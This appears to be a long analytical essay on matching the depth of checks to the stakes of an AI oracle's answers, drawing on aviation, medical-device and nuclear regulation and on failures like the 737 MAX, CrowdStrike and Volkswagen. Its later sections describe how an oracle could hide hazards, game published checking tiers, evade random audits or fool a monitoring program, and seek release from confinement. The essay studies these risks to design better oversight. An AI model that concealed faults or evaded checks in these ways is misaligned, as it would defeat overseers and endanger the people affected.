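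Researchers can see a harm without recognising it, though. One case of liver failure among 3,000 patients could easily look like bad luck. A trial that follows patients for one year also can't detect a harm that takes five years to develop, however many patients the trial enrols.

The World Health Organization's guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes describes a similar sequence. Researchers start in the laboratory, move to confined trials in large cages or isolated places, then make staged open releases, and continue surveillance after deployment. The sequence works well for mosquitoes whose modification dies out in the wild, since researchers can end a trial by stopping the releases.

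Testing in stages works less well for gene drives, which are genetic changes that carriers pass to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half. With a perfect gene drive, a mosquito lacks the change only if both parents lacked it. If 1 mosquito in 1,000 carries it at first, 98 per cent will carry it after 12 generations, or about a year if a generation takes a month. Real gene drives may spread more slowly because they weaken their carriers or some mosquitoes are resistant. But if a drive can spread from a few insects, a small open trial may turn into full deployment without anyone deciding to expand it. Researchers then have to use cage trials to answer questions that a drug developer could leave to a later phase.

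### Designs that limit their own effects

Engineers can also make the product itself easier to stop. One kind of modified mosquito carries a gene that kills its female offspring before they mature. The male offspring pass the gene on for a while, but it disappears once releases stop. The drawback is that the developer has to keep releasing insects for as long as people want the benefit.

The oracle could give the solvent-eating microbe a similar limit by making it depend on a nutrient that soil doesn't contain. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so if a mutation let 1 cell in 100 million live without the nutrient, around 10,000 cells per litre could do so. A second safeguard with the same failure rate would cut the expected number to 0.0001 per litre if the two failed independently, but it would add no protection if the same mutation disabled both.

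Such limits affect only how long the microbe lives, so it could still turn the solvent into something toxic before it died. The safeguard is also part of the oracle's answer, so checkers should verify it fully before using it to justify a lower tier for the microbe.

### Restricting the answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) restrict what the oracle can output. They assume that at least one possible output would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and that the oracle would choose that output if it could. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can therefore only choose from a list of answers that people have drawn up beforehand and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". It could also be a list of companies, if the question is whose shares will rise most in the next week. The oracle's reward would then depend on where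 its choice ranks, from 1 for the best company to 0 for the worst.

Each reward must depend only on the next answer. If the oracle's reward depended on a longer series, it might give answers that were each safe but together led people to release it. Splitting a question between two oracles carries a similar risk. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't test the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and verify one part at a time.

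They also warn against questions whose answers affect the outcome. If the oracle names a company and investors rush to buy its shares, the prediction may come true only because the oracle made it. Other answers are hard to score even afterwards. To judge the oracle's choice of research project, they suggest funding that project and another picked at random, then comparing the two.

People with limited checking capacity can check the list once and use it many times. A doctor could ask the oracle to choose among 32 approved drugs, each with a long safety record. But an oracle that can only choose from a list is much less useful for inventing things. A bacterial genome of four million letters takes about eight million bits to specify, and people can't put a genome on a list of safe ones before anyone has thought of it.

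A short answer can still have high stakes, as with the dam. The oracle may pick a drug from its list that is safe for most patients but fatal for the one being treated. The list limits what the oracle can tell people, but someone still has to judge what people will do with each item on it.

### Where trial and error fails

Acting in stages depends on people seeing what went wrong and fixing it before the next step. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes several ways this can fail. It is mainly about building AI that does what people want, but several of its examples are physical products.

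In the best-known example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that people could build in a garage, and the AI supplies a design that works as promised. The inventor puts the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and it can. Testing more generators would not have revealed this, because none of them would have exploded in normal use. By the time someone discovers the danger, the plans have spread widely. This is a serious problem for triage because the intended use, powering a house, looks modest and easy to reverse.

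Leaded petrol is Wentworth's example of a fault that takes too long to appear. The lead made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test of the fuel would not have shown what the exhaust did to the population, and in Wentworth's account only decades of large-scale use could. That account is too generous to the people who sold the fuel, since lead was already a known poison and workers making the additive died in 1924. But those early signs came from heavy exposure in factories, and there were no measurements of the slower harm from small doses. Staged action would have helped only if somebody had measured that harm for long enough.

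Harms can also go unnoticed because people have a reason not to report them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages without fixing the errors. He argues that training an AI on human approval has a similar effect, because it removes the faults that reviewers notice and favours the ones they miss. An oracle trained on the results of light checks could develop the same bias, so that its answers would pass more often and their remaining faults would take longer to find.

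A reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), accepts most of these dangers but disputes that they make failure certain. It considers whether a very careful team could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step. It estimates a 25 per cent chance of disaster from sudden jumps in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. The figures are guesses, presented as thinking out loud.

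A commenter on the reply objects that people who use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hard to measure often misunderstand how the two are related, but adds that some fields make progress anyway because enough customers can recognise a bad product. The bracket has such customers, because a factory soon notices spoiled parts. A river has no such customers, so before anyone releases the microbe, somebody has to decide what to measure there, for how many years, and which result would be bad enough to act on.

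Even good measurements come too late if people can't contain the first trial. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. An AI could warn him that the powder will explode, but he lacks the chemistry to judge the claim, and testing it is itself dangerous because he would have to mix explosives in his own yard. People can test the microbe in sealed tanks first, but eventually they have to try it outdoors, even if they start with isolated plots. If the microbe spreads faster than they can remove it, that first outdoor trial is irreversible and needs the full check they might have planned to save for large-scale use.

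## How do aviation, medicine and nuclear power match checking to consequences?

Someone has to put the microbe in the top tier before anyone releases it outdoors, and that person needs rules for deciding. Aircraft makers, medical regulators and nuclear plant operators have sorted products this way for decades. The industries differ over who chooses the tier and what evidence that person needs, and some well-known failures began with a tier that was wrong or out of date.

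### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept for software on civil aircraft. It has five levels, and a program's level depends on the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if the program failed. The company developing the system proposes the level after a safety assessment, before its programmers start applying DO-178C. In the assessment, engineers list the system's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and trace each outcome back to the software. Even a ten-line program gets the top level if an error in it could bring the aircraft down.

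Each level comes with a list of objectives, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. The European aviation regulator, in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, expects applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level. Some objectives require independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that this means someone who did not produce an item has to verify it. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, gives these counts:

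| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Other widely quoted tables list three fewer objectives that need an independent checker at each level from A to D, but the pattern is the same. Going from D to C more than doubles the number of objectives but adds only 3 independent checks. Going from B to A adds only 2 objectives but requires an independent checker for 12 more, so developers do much the same work and other people verify more of it.

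The tests also become stricter from level C to level A. Suppose a program should push the aircraft's nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot is off and the flaps are up. At level C, the tests must run every line of code, and one test with all three conditions true could do that. At level B, the decision must also come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes four. If the programmer forgot the condition about the flaps, the two level B tests might miss the error, but the four level A tests would catch it. None of these tests would reveal that the angle sensor can give false readings, because the program would respond to a false reading as its specification requires.

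The target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate far too low to confirm by testing. Confidence in the software therefore depends on meeting DO-178C's objectives, but the standard doesn't explain why meeting them should be enough. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center had to reconstruct that argument in a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

### Medical devices

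The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides which tier of regulation a medical device falls into. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes about 1,700 generic types, each in one of three classes. All three classes are subject to general controls, such as rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II adds special controls for the particular type of device, and Class III usually adds premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. A tongue depressor is in Class I, an infusion pump in Class II and a pacemaker in Class III.

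As ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics* notes, most Class I devices need no submission before they go on sale. Most Class II devices go through a lighter review called 510(k), which seldom requires a clinical trial. The manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

The FDA sets the class for each type of device, but the manufacturer states what its product is for and which earlier product it resembles. If the product resembles nothing on the market, it starts in Class III by law, and the manufacturer can ask the FDA to move it down. The FDA may lower the class of an existing type only if scientific evidence shows that the lower class's controls would be sufficient. Since 2012, Congress has required the FDA to publish its reclassifications each year, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and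 Reclassification*. A similar default would suit the microbe. Reviewers could insist on a full check without first proving the microbe dangerous, unless its developer showed that a light check was enough.

### Computer models that support a decision

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much testing a computer model of a medical device needs. The user rates the model's risk by combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. A higher risk calls for more rigorous tests of the code, the calculations and the match with physical experiments.

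The FDA applied the same reasoning to AI in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarizes the guidance as a seven-step process. The company states the question, defines the AI's role in answering it and rates the risk. It then plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the AI is good enough for the role.

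In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home after a dose, and the rest should stay in hospital. A wrong prediction could kill someone, and the AI alone makes the decision, so the risk is high. In another example, an AI checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium.

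In the cost-and-loss rule, the consequence corresponds to *L*, and the influence corresponds to the chance that a wrong answer gets past all the other evidence. If later trials would catch 95 per cent of faults in the oracle's drug candidate, the expected harm from a faulty answer would be a twentieth of what it would be if doctors prescribed the drug on the basis of the oracle's answer alone. This holds only if the oracle did not also design the trials or analyse their results.

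The draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so it would not apply to the oracle's proposal of a molecule. A company could still apply the draft to an AI's prediction of the right dose. The draft is also not binding. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026, and the guidances listed in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* in June included no final version. The list did include general principles for good AI practice, issued in January 2026.

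### Nuclear plant equipment

US nuclear regulations have long labelled some equipment "safety-related", and this equipment must meet special requirements for quality records, testing and earthquake resistance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a rule known as 10 CFR 50.69, lets plants re-sort their equipment by how much it matters to safety.

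The current version of eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sets out how a nuclear plant must categorize its equipment by risk. The plant must have a probabilistic risk assessment, reviewed by outside experts, that models how combinations of failures could lead to a severe accident. A panel at the plant then considers every function of a system, including functions the model leaves out. The panel must include experts in risk assessment, safety analysis, operations, design and systems engineering. It must categorize whole systems, not just the parts that would be cheaper to downgrade.

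If a safety-related item turns out to matter little, the plant may drop many of the special requirements, but it must still inspect and test the item periodically and fix any problems. The NRC allows no relaxation for items that matter a great deal. Some of these were never labelled safety-related, and the plant must make sure that their treatment supports the reliability assumed in the risk assessment. The plant must review the sorting at least once every two refuelling outages, or roughly every three to four years.

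The NRC approves a plant's process for sorting its systems rather than each decision. The plant then does not have to return to the NRC for another review as long as it stays within the approved process. NRC inspectors later examine three to five of the sorted systems.

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, tried this approach before the rule existed. In NRC's *Joint Subcommittees on Plant Operations and Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001), the plant's staff described sorting more than 40,000 items in 29 systems over 18 to 20 months. A working group rated each item, and an expert panel reviewed the results. If an item was also in the risk model, it got the higher of the model's rating and the group's. A member who disagreed with a decision could send it to a more senior panel.

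In the model, the reactor core would suffer damage about once in 85,000 years. An item was automatically rated high if losing it would raise that frequency more than a hundredfold, to at least once in about 850 years. George Apostolakis, the subcommittee chairman, pointed out that this threshold is relative. He imagined adding a system so unreliable that it damaged the core about once in 2,000 years. Losing an item that had been right at the threshold would then raise the total frequency by a factor of only 3.3. The item would lose its automatic high rating, although losing it would be just as dangerous as before and the plant would be less safe.

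People sorting an oracle's answers would have the same problem if they always gave full checks to the riskiest 1 per cent. As users asked more dangerous questions, an answer could drop out of that 1 per cent without becoming any safer. An absolute risk threshold avoids this, but the number of full checks then varies.

The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001) reports that the risk model determined the ratings of only about 6 per cent of the plant's items, and the panel rated the other 94 per cent using expert judgement. The exercise also found 372 important items that the old label had not covered, and the plant promised to upgrade them as far as possible.

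Nobody had a model of how much the special requirements improved reliability, so the plant assumed that the downgraded items would fail ten times as often without them, and calculated that the added risk was still small. Records from normal operation showed similar failure rates with and without the requirements, but they reveal little about how the items would perform in earthquakes and accidents, which many of the requirements are meant for. The committee recommended approval but warned that other plants might not be able to copy the approach.

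### How large is the top tier?

Triage saves effort only if most answers can safely go in the lower tiers. Judging by the available counts, the top tier usually seems to hold a minority of cases, but its size varies widely.

| Group | Share in the top tier |
|---|---|
| Types of medical device, by a commonly quoted estimate | about 10% |
| Medical devices that passed an FDA review, 2003–2007 | about 1.4% |
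| Nuclear equipment labelled safety-related | about 25% |
| Other nuclear equipment | about 1% |

The estimate of how device types divide among the FDA's three classes is old and hard to trace. PolicyRisk's *FDA Medical Device Classifications* puts about 47 per cent of devices in Class I, and the figures usually given with it are 43 per cent for Class II and 10 per cent for Class III.

The 1.4 per cent comes from counts that the US Government Accountability Office published in 2009. Over five years the FDA cleared about 12,160 submissions through the lighter 510(k) route and approved about 170 original applications for premarket approval. The share is much smaller than 10 per cent partly because one type of device can include hundreds of products.

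The nuclear figures are from *Optimizing RMS Design* (Mohammadian, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at a company that sells radiation monitors. They agree with *Applying 10 CFR 50.69* (Wysor), which reports that South Texas rated 76 per cent of its safety-related items as having low significance. The two sources may overlap, since Mohammadian gives approximate results "to date" without listing the plants. If a fifth of all the items in a plant are safety-related, about 6 per cent of the total belong in the top tier, and if half are, about 13 per cent do.

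The sorting method also affects the ratings. Slides that the South Texas Project prepared for the NRC appear to show that the number of items rated high in one system, out of about 1,400, rose from 6 to 120 after the plant revised its method, with much the same equipment.

Aircraft makers don't publish how much of their software is at level A, and there seems to be no public count of how companies rate their models under V&V 40. So the evidence is thin for two of the four schemes, and all the evidence concerns things people had already decided to build. The questions people put to an oracle could be more dangerous overall, or much safer if most users asked for low-risk things such as brackets.

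If the oracle gives 10,000 usable answers a year, fully checking a top tier of 1 per cent would keep about 100 experts busy all year. A top tier of 25 per cent would need 2,500 experts. Only the smaller tier would be easy to staff, though both are a minority of the answers.

### A rating that did not keep up: the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement each time it activated. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the original requirement that a second kind of sensor detect a sharp manoeuvre, so a false reading from one angle sensor could trigger MCAS.

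Boeing had rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and did not raise the rating when it gave the system more power. US rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had rated unwanted activation as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

The lower rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and countering it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault itself, which would also have set off several other alarms. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people in total.

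Boeing's MCAS software did what its specification required, so it would probably have passed stricter testing of the code. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers at the FAA didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. They had reviewed a safety assessment of a weaker version.

An oracle's answer can come to need a higher tier of checking in the same way, for example if a factory that tested the microbe in a sealed tank later connects the tank to an outdoor pond. Each tier assignment should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as "sealed tank, 500 litres", and expire when any of them changes.

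### The wrong tier for a small update: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It sent its customers two kinds of update. It tested new program code extensively and released it in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It checked small data files describing new attack methods with an automatic validator, then sent them to every customer almost at once, because attackers move quickly.

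On 19 July 2024, one of these data files required the software to read a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. A separate fault in the validator let the file through. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many of the computers could no longer start properly, so they couldn't download the correction, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand.

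CrowdStrike had in effect set the tier of checking by the kind of file instead of by what the file could do. The same privileged program read both data and code, and a fault in either could crash the computer, even though data looked less dangerous. A similar rule for an oracle might allow light checks for "small changes to an approved design". If one of those changes removed the gene that keeps the microbe dependent on a laboratory nutrient, the design would lose its most important safeguard after only a light check.

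CrowdStrike had a good reason to move fast, because a company that waits a week to describe a new attack may leave its customers open to it. That is a reason to shorten the check, but not to send the file to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and stopped. It has since added staged releases for these files.

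### What device recalls show about the lighter route

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA judged that the device could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 had premarket approval, 8 had been exempt from review, and 4 were counterfeit or fell into other categories.

The 71 per cent does not by itself show that the lighter route is much more dangerous, because most devices take that route. 510k Database's *Device Classification* counts 166,200 clearance records from 1980 to 2025. By the Government Accountability Office's figures, nearly 99 per cent of the devices that passed one of the two reviews went through 510(k). On those figures, there were about 7 high-risk recalls per 1,000 clearances, compared with about 124 per 1,000 original premarket approvals. The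 second rate falls to about 25 per 1,000 if approved changes to existing Class III devices also count as approvals.

These rates are rough because the recalls and approvals cover different years, and some recalled devices had been on sale for much longer. They also don't show that premarket approval makes devices worse. A failed pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a failed thermometer, so recalls of Class III devices are more often serious. The lower rate for 510(k) devices is roughly what we would expect if devices were sorted well by risk.

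A tier with a low failure rate can still contain most of the serious failures if it handles enough cases. About four times as many of the high-risk recalls came from the lighter route as from the stricter one, because so many more devices took it. If 7 in 1,000 of the oracle's lightly checked answers led to a failure that serious, the 9,900 such answers in a year would lead to about 70 failures.

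To tell whether deeper checks would have helped, we would need to know how many of the 80 devices had faults that premarket approval would have revealed. A clinical trial might show that an implant wears out too soon, but it would not catch a contaminated batch made three years later. Recall counts also leave out harm that nobody traced to a device.

The Accountability Office's report gives clearer evidence of a tiering failure. The FDA cleared 228 devices in Class III, the top tier, through 510(k), a lower-tier check. Congress had intended the FDA either to require premarket approval for these older device types or to move them to a lower class, but for some the FDA had done neither.

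Some artificial hips with metal balls and sockets reached patients this way. In 2010 DePuy recalled one family of these hips after data showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had performed about 93,000 operations with them worldwide. Even after a successful recall, replacing an implant requires more surgery.

The 510(k) comparison can also weaken over time. A new hip may resemble an earlier one, which resembled one before that, until the latest design has little in common with the one doctors know best. Reviewers could make the same mistake with an oracle if they approved each microbe because it differed only slightly from the last. They could avoid this by comparing each new microbe with the most recent one to pass a full check.

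### Who chooses the tier, and what they gain from a low one

Boeing rated its own flight-control function, and CrowdStrike decided how to test its own files. Nuclear plants rate their own equipment, and under the FDA's draft, drug companies would rate their own AI models before discussing them with the agency. This is practical because the people who build something usually know most about it, but they also pay for the checks.

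Sorting a system at a nuclear plant costs about $100,000 on average and takes three months, according to Mohammadian. The plant can then buy cheaper parts for downgraded equipment, saving an average of 85 per cent on pressure gauges and 79 per cent on valves. One plant saved $1.2 million on 21 valves. Mohammadian also quotes the head of one operator's programme, who had "never met an RMS [radiation monitoring system] application that couldn't be recategorized".

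This doesn't show that anyone chose a wrong tier. Much of the equipment may matter little to safety, and operators can spend the savings on equipment that matters more. But the savings come with a plant's next order, while the harm from a mistaken downgrade might appear only in a rare accident. Use of the rule is also growing. In February 2026 the NRC, on its own initiative, removed an obstacle that had prevented two reactors from applying (NRC, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4*, 2026).

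Boeing was under pressure to limit pilot training as well as certification work. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found a 2013 document in which employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more of both. Boeing had also promised one airline $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

Even an honest developer can face such pressure. Suppose a company with assets of $10 million wants to release the microbe, which would do $10 billion of damage if it were harmful. The company can lose no more than it owns, so it counts the loss as 100,000 expert hours, the same as for the drug. It would therefore choose replication. Its calculation is correct but leaves out losses that fall on other people. When those are included, the total cost of replication is nearly ten times that of a full check.

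Sorting errors are serious even if they are rare. Suppose 100 of the oracle's 10,000 answers are as dangerous as the microbe, and the person sorting them mistakenly sends 5 to the light tier. With the earlier figures, each of those 5 has a residual risk of 1.4 million hours, or 7 million in total. The 95 that get full checks have 40,000 each, or 3.8 million. The 5 misplaced answers account for nearly two-thirds of the risk. Once more than about 3 per cent of the dangerous answers are in the wrong tier, reducing sorting errors matters more than improving the full check.

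If the sorter, out of caution, also sends 1 per cent of the 9,900 harmless answers to the top tier, the number of full checks roughly doubles, from 95 to 194. People under pressure to clear the queue would then have another reason to move answers to a lower tier.

The existing schemes suggest some remedies. People can start new kinds of answer in the top tier, as the FDA does with new kinds of device. They can have two groups rate each answer separately and use the higher rating, much as South Texas did with its model and working group. An independent body could re-sort a random sample from the light tier, including answers that have caused no trouble. For this to work, its staff must not lose money or favour for moving an answer to a higher tier.

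Unlike the older Canadian guidance, none of the four schemes gives reversibility a separate score. This matters less in aviation, where a catastrophic failure is permanent almost by definition. A scheme for checking an oracle's answers would need to add such a score.

### Where the comparison with an oracle breaks down

These schemes work best when people understand how something can fail. Engineers know what happens when a valve sticks, and they have records of thousands of valves. The panel at South Texas could rate most items by judgement because its members had run the plant for years. Nobody would have that experience with a microbe unlike any natural one. If the oracle could predict the microbe's behaviour much better than the panel could, the panel might have to ask it what could go wrong, and the panel's choice of tier would then depend on another unchecked answer.

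The schemes also assume that the designers aren't hiding faults, but even human designers sometimes do. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But a regulator can question employees, search their messages and prosecute them, and some employees will report what they know. These powers are much less useful against an AI whose reasoning people can't follow.

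A designer who wanted to hide a fault could put it in a tier that gets light checks, and several such faults could take effect together. South Texas could test its downgraded items by multiplying their failure rates by ten and seeing whether the plant stayed safe, because valves fail regardless of how closely anyone inspects them. Multiplying the rate of accidental failures would not reveal the risk from deliberate faults.

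## What changes if the AI may have hidden the hazard?

A concealed hazard is a harmful property of a design or plan that ordinary checks do not reveal. It may be there by accident. For example, the oracle that designed the solvent-eating microbe may not have known that the microbe releases a toxin in cold soil. Or something may have selected the hazard for its ability to pass the checks. This could be the oracle itself, a person who tampered with the oracle, or a training process that rewarded answers for passing.

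Accidental faults occur regardless of where checkers look, so a check that caught 98 per cent of past faults should catch about 98 per cent of similar faults in future. That record is of little use in predicting whether the check will catch a fault selected to survive it, because such a fault will be somewhere the checkers don't look.

### Why the fault rate and the detection probability stop being fixed

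In the cost-and-loss rule, the residual risk after a check is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Suppose that harmful faults in microbes come in 50 equally common kinds, and that the full check always finds 49 of them but never the fiftieth. If faults are accidental, the detection probability *d* is 0.98. With a fault rate *p* of 2 per cent and a loss *L* of 100 million expert hours, the residual risk is 40,000 hours. A designer who knows the check and wants to hide a fault will use the fiftieth kind. Then *d* is zero and the residual risk is 2 million hours, the same as with no check.

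The fault rate *p* also changes, because accidental faults depend on how hard the question is, while deliberate faults depend on what the designer could gain and the chance of getting caught. The rate of deliberate faults could be zero for a thousand brackets and close to one for the only microbe that matters. The thousand-answer test described earlier would still limit the share of bad answers, but a hostile designer chooses which answers are bad.

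The two numbers also affect each other. A better check may discourage the designer from hiding a hazard, which lowers *p* and makes the check worth more than the rule suggests. Or the designer may switch to a fault that the better check also misses, and then the extra work achieves nothing.

A test can become much less likely to detect a problem when someone deliberately hides it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. This test is good at finding accidental faults, such as a worn-out catalyst. But from the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

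In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions they had measured from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a car from a different maker mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used for it.

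Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test every week without finding anything. The road test worked because it measured the cars in real use, which the software did not detect as a test. Likewise, a microbe whose harmful property appeared only outdoors would pass every test in a sealed tank. But the microbe is harder to check in real use than the cars were, because an outdoor trial may be irreversible.

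The reader who commented on Muehlhauser's post had this kind of hazard in mind, a microbe that makes healthy bacon as intended but also does something else. The reader thought a list of every design the oracle had considered, with its reasons for rejecting them, would be too much for people to check.

Another commenter suggested a separate program, outside the oracle's control, to read the oracle's records and answer questions about them. The reader replied that a clever oracle might reason in a way that made its records look innocent to a simple program, and that a program clever enough to notice might cooperate with the oracle. The other commenter answered that such a trick would need extra computing, which would show up in electricity use. Both said they had not thought about it much.

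### Triage as an inspection game

Tax authorities, ticket inspectors and arms-control agencies deal with people who adapt to their checks. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) stress that the inspector has limited resources and that the other side can manipulate the data the inspector relies on.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a version of the inspection game in which an inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. The inspectee can break the rules in any period and sees when the inspector comes. If the inspector comes during a violation, the game ends and the inspectee incurs a penalty of *b* times what the violation would have brought. If the inspector stays away, the inspectee keeps the gain, even if a later inspection catches another violation.

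A fixed timetable fails because the inspectee will act on the other days. The inspector has to choose at random, and with one inspection left the best chance of using it now is

1/(*n* + *b*).

With ten periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is 1/10 in the second period, 1/9 in the third, and so on.

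Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this schedule in advance, the inspectee will obey the rules as long as an inspection remains. After that, the inspectee can safely break them. In the ten-period example, the inspection comes before the last period 9 times in 11, leaving at least one period without any risk of inspection. People auditing an oracle's answers can avoid this by giving every answer the same independent chance of an audit, instead of using up a yearly quota that the oracle could count.

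In von Stengel's model, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how much each violation is worth, so the inspector doesn't need to know. But the model assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the gain. People can retrain an oracle or shut it down, but they can't make either penalty a thousand times worse for a harmful microbe than for a harmful drug.

If the checking tiers are published, a hostile designer can predict which answers will get only a light check and make a dangerous answer look like one of them. Sorters sometimes put dangerous answers in the light tier by accident, but a hostile designer would try to cause that mistake. Suppose that a full check catches 98 per cent of hazards, that the light check catches none, and that people audit 2 per cent of light-tier answers with a check that catches 80 per cent. A hazard would then get through the top tier 2 per cent of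 the time and through the light tier 98.4 per cent of the time, so getting it into the light tier would make it about 49 times as likely to go undetected.

### What random audits can catch

If an audit reaches 2 per cent of light-tier answers and finds a fault 80 per cent of the time, the chance of catching any one bad answer is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of *k* bad answers is 1 − 0.984*ᵏ*, which rises steadily:

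| Bad answers in the light tier | Chance that audits catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 43 | 50% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 300 | 99% |

Random audits can therefore expose a repeated hazard. If an oracle regularly put a weak joint in its brackets, auditors would on average catch it at about the 62nd bad bracket. If each bad bracket did 500 hours of damage, the total by then would be about 31,000 hours, which is serious but bearable for a large industry. The auditors could then recall the other brackets and stop trusting the oracle.

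The same audits are almost useless against a single catastrophic attempt. An oracle that gave 9,899 honest answers and one disastrous one would get the disastrous one past the audits 98.4 per cent of the time, and its good record would make people less suspicious. The chance of catching a single bad answer rises only in proportion to the share of answers audited. With 9,900 light-tier answers a year and 40 hours per audit, auditing 2 per cent takes about four full-time experts. An even chance of catching the bad answer would require auditing 62.5 per cent, which would take about 124 experts.

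The threat of an audit might deter the designer. If success brings a gain of *G* and detection brings a penalty of *P*, trying is worthwhile when 0.984*G* is greater than 0.016*P*, so the penalty would have to be more than 61 times the gain to prevent an attempt. Nobody knows what an AI would count as a penalty, and a designer that expected to be beyond anyone's control after one success might not care about being penalized.

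### Setting the tier by the worst case

Audits can't stop a single attempt, so the light tier is safe only if no single answer in it can do great harm. Assuming the worst about an answer means setting *p* to 1 and *d* to 0, which makes the residual risk equal to *L*. The tier therefore has to depend on the worst harm that acting on the answer could cause. The person sorting the answers should ask what would happen if the design were harmful in the way that would be worst for its users.

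The worst case for one bracket in one machine is that a motor falls on somebody. That is serious but limited, because a steel bracket can't copy itself or leave the factory, and the sorter knows this without trusting anything in the drawing. The harm from the drug is limited by the number of people who take it, so a first trial with 30 volunteers can harm at most 30 people. The genome has no comparable limit, because a living thing that copies itself might do almost anything its four million letters can encode.

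People can reduce the worst-case harm with barriers they built themselves. A sealed tank from an ordinary supplier limits what the microbe can reach, whatever its genome contains. The microbe's dependence on a laboratory nutrient is not such a barrier, because the oracle designed that dependence.

The oracle's own account of the risk cannot justify a lower tier. If the oracle reports that the microbe dies in sunlight, that report is another unchecked answer, and a designer hiding a hazard would want people to believe it. A warning from the oracle can justify a higher tier, since a false warning usually does no worse than waste a check. But an oracle could use up all the full checks by raising alarms about harmless brackets, so people should also count how many of its warnings turn out to be true.

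This rule would expand the top tier to include almost every organism and many computer programs, since even a short program can do anything the computer running it allows. To keep the number of full checks manageable, people would have to spend more on tanks, isolated computers and small trials, which make the worst outcome less severe for many answers at once.

### Limiting the oracle to a random subset

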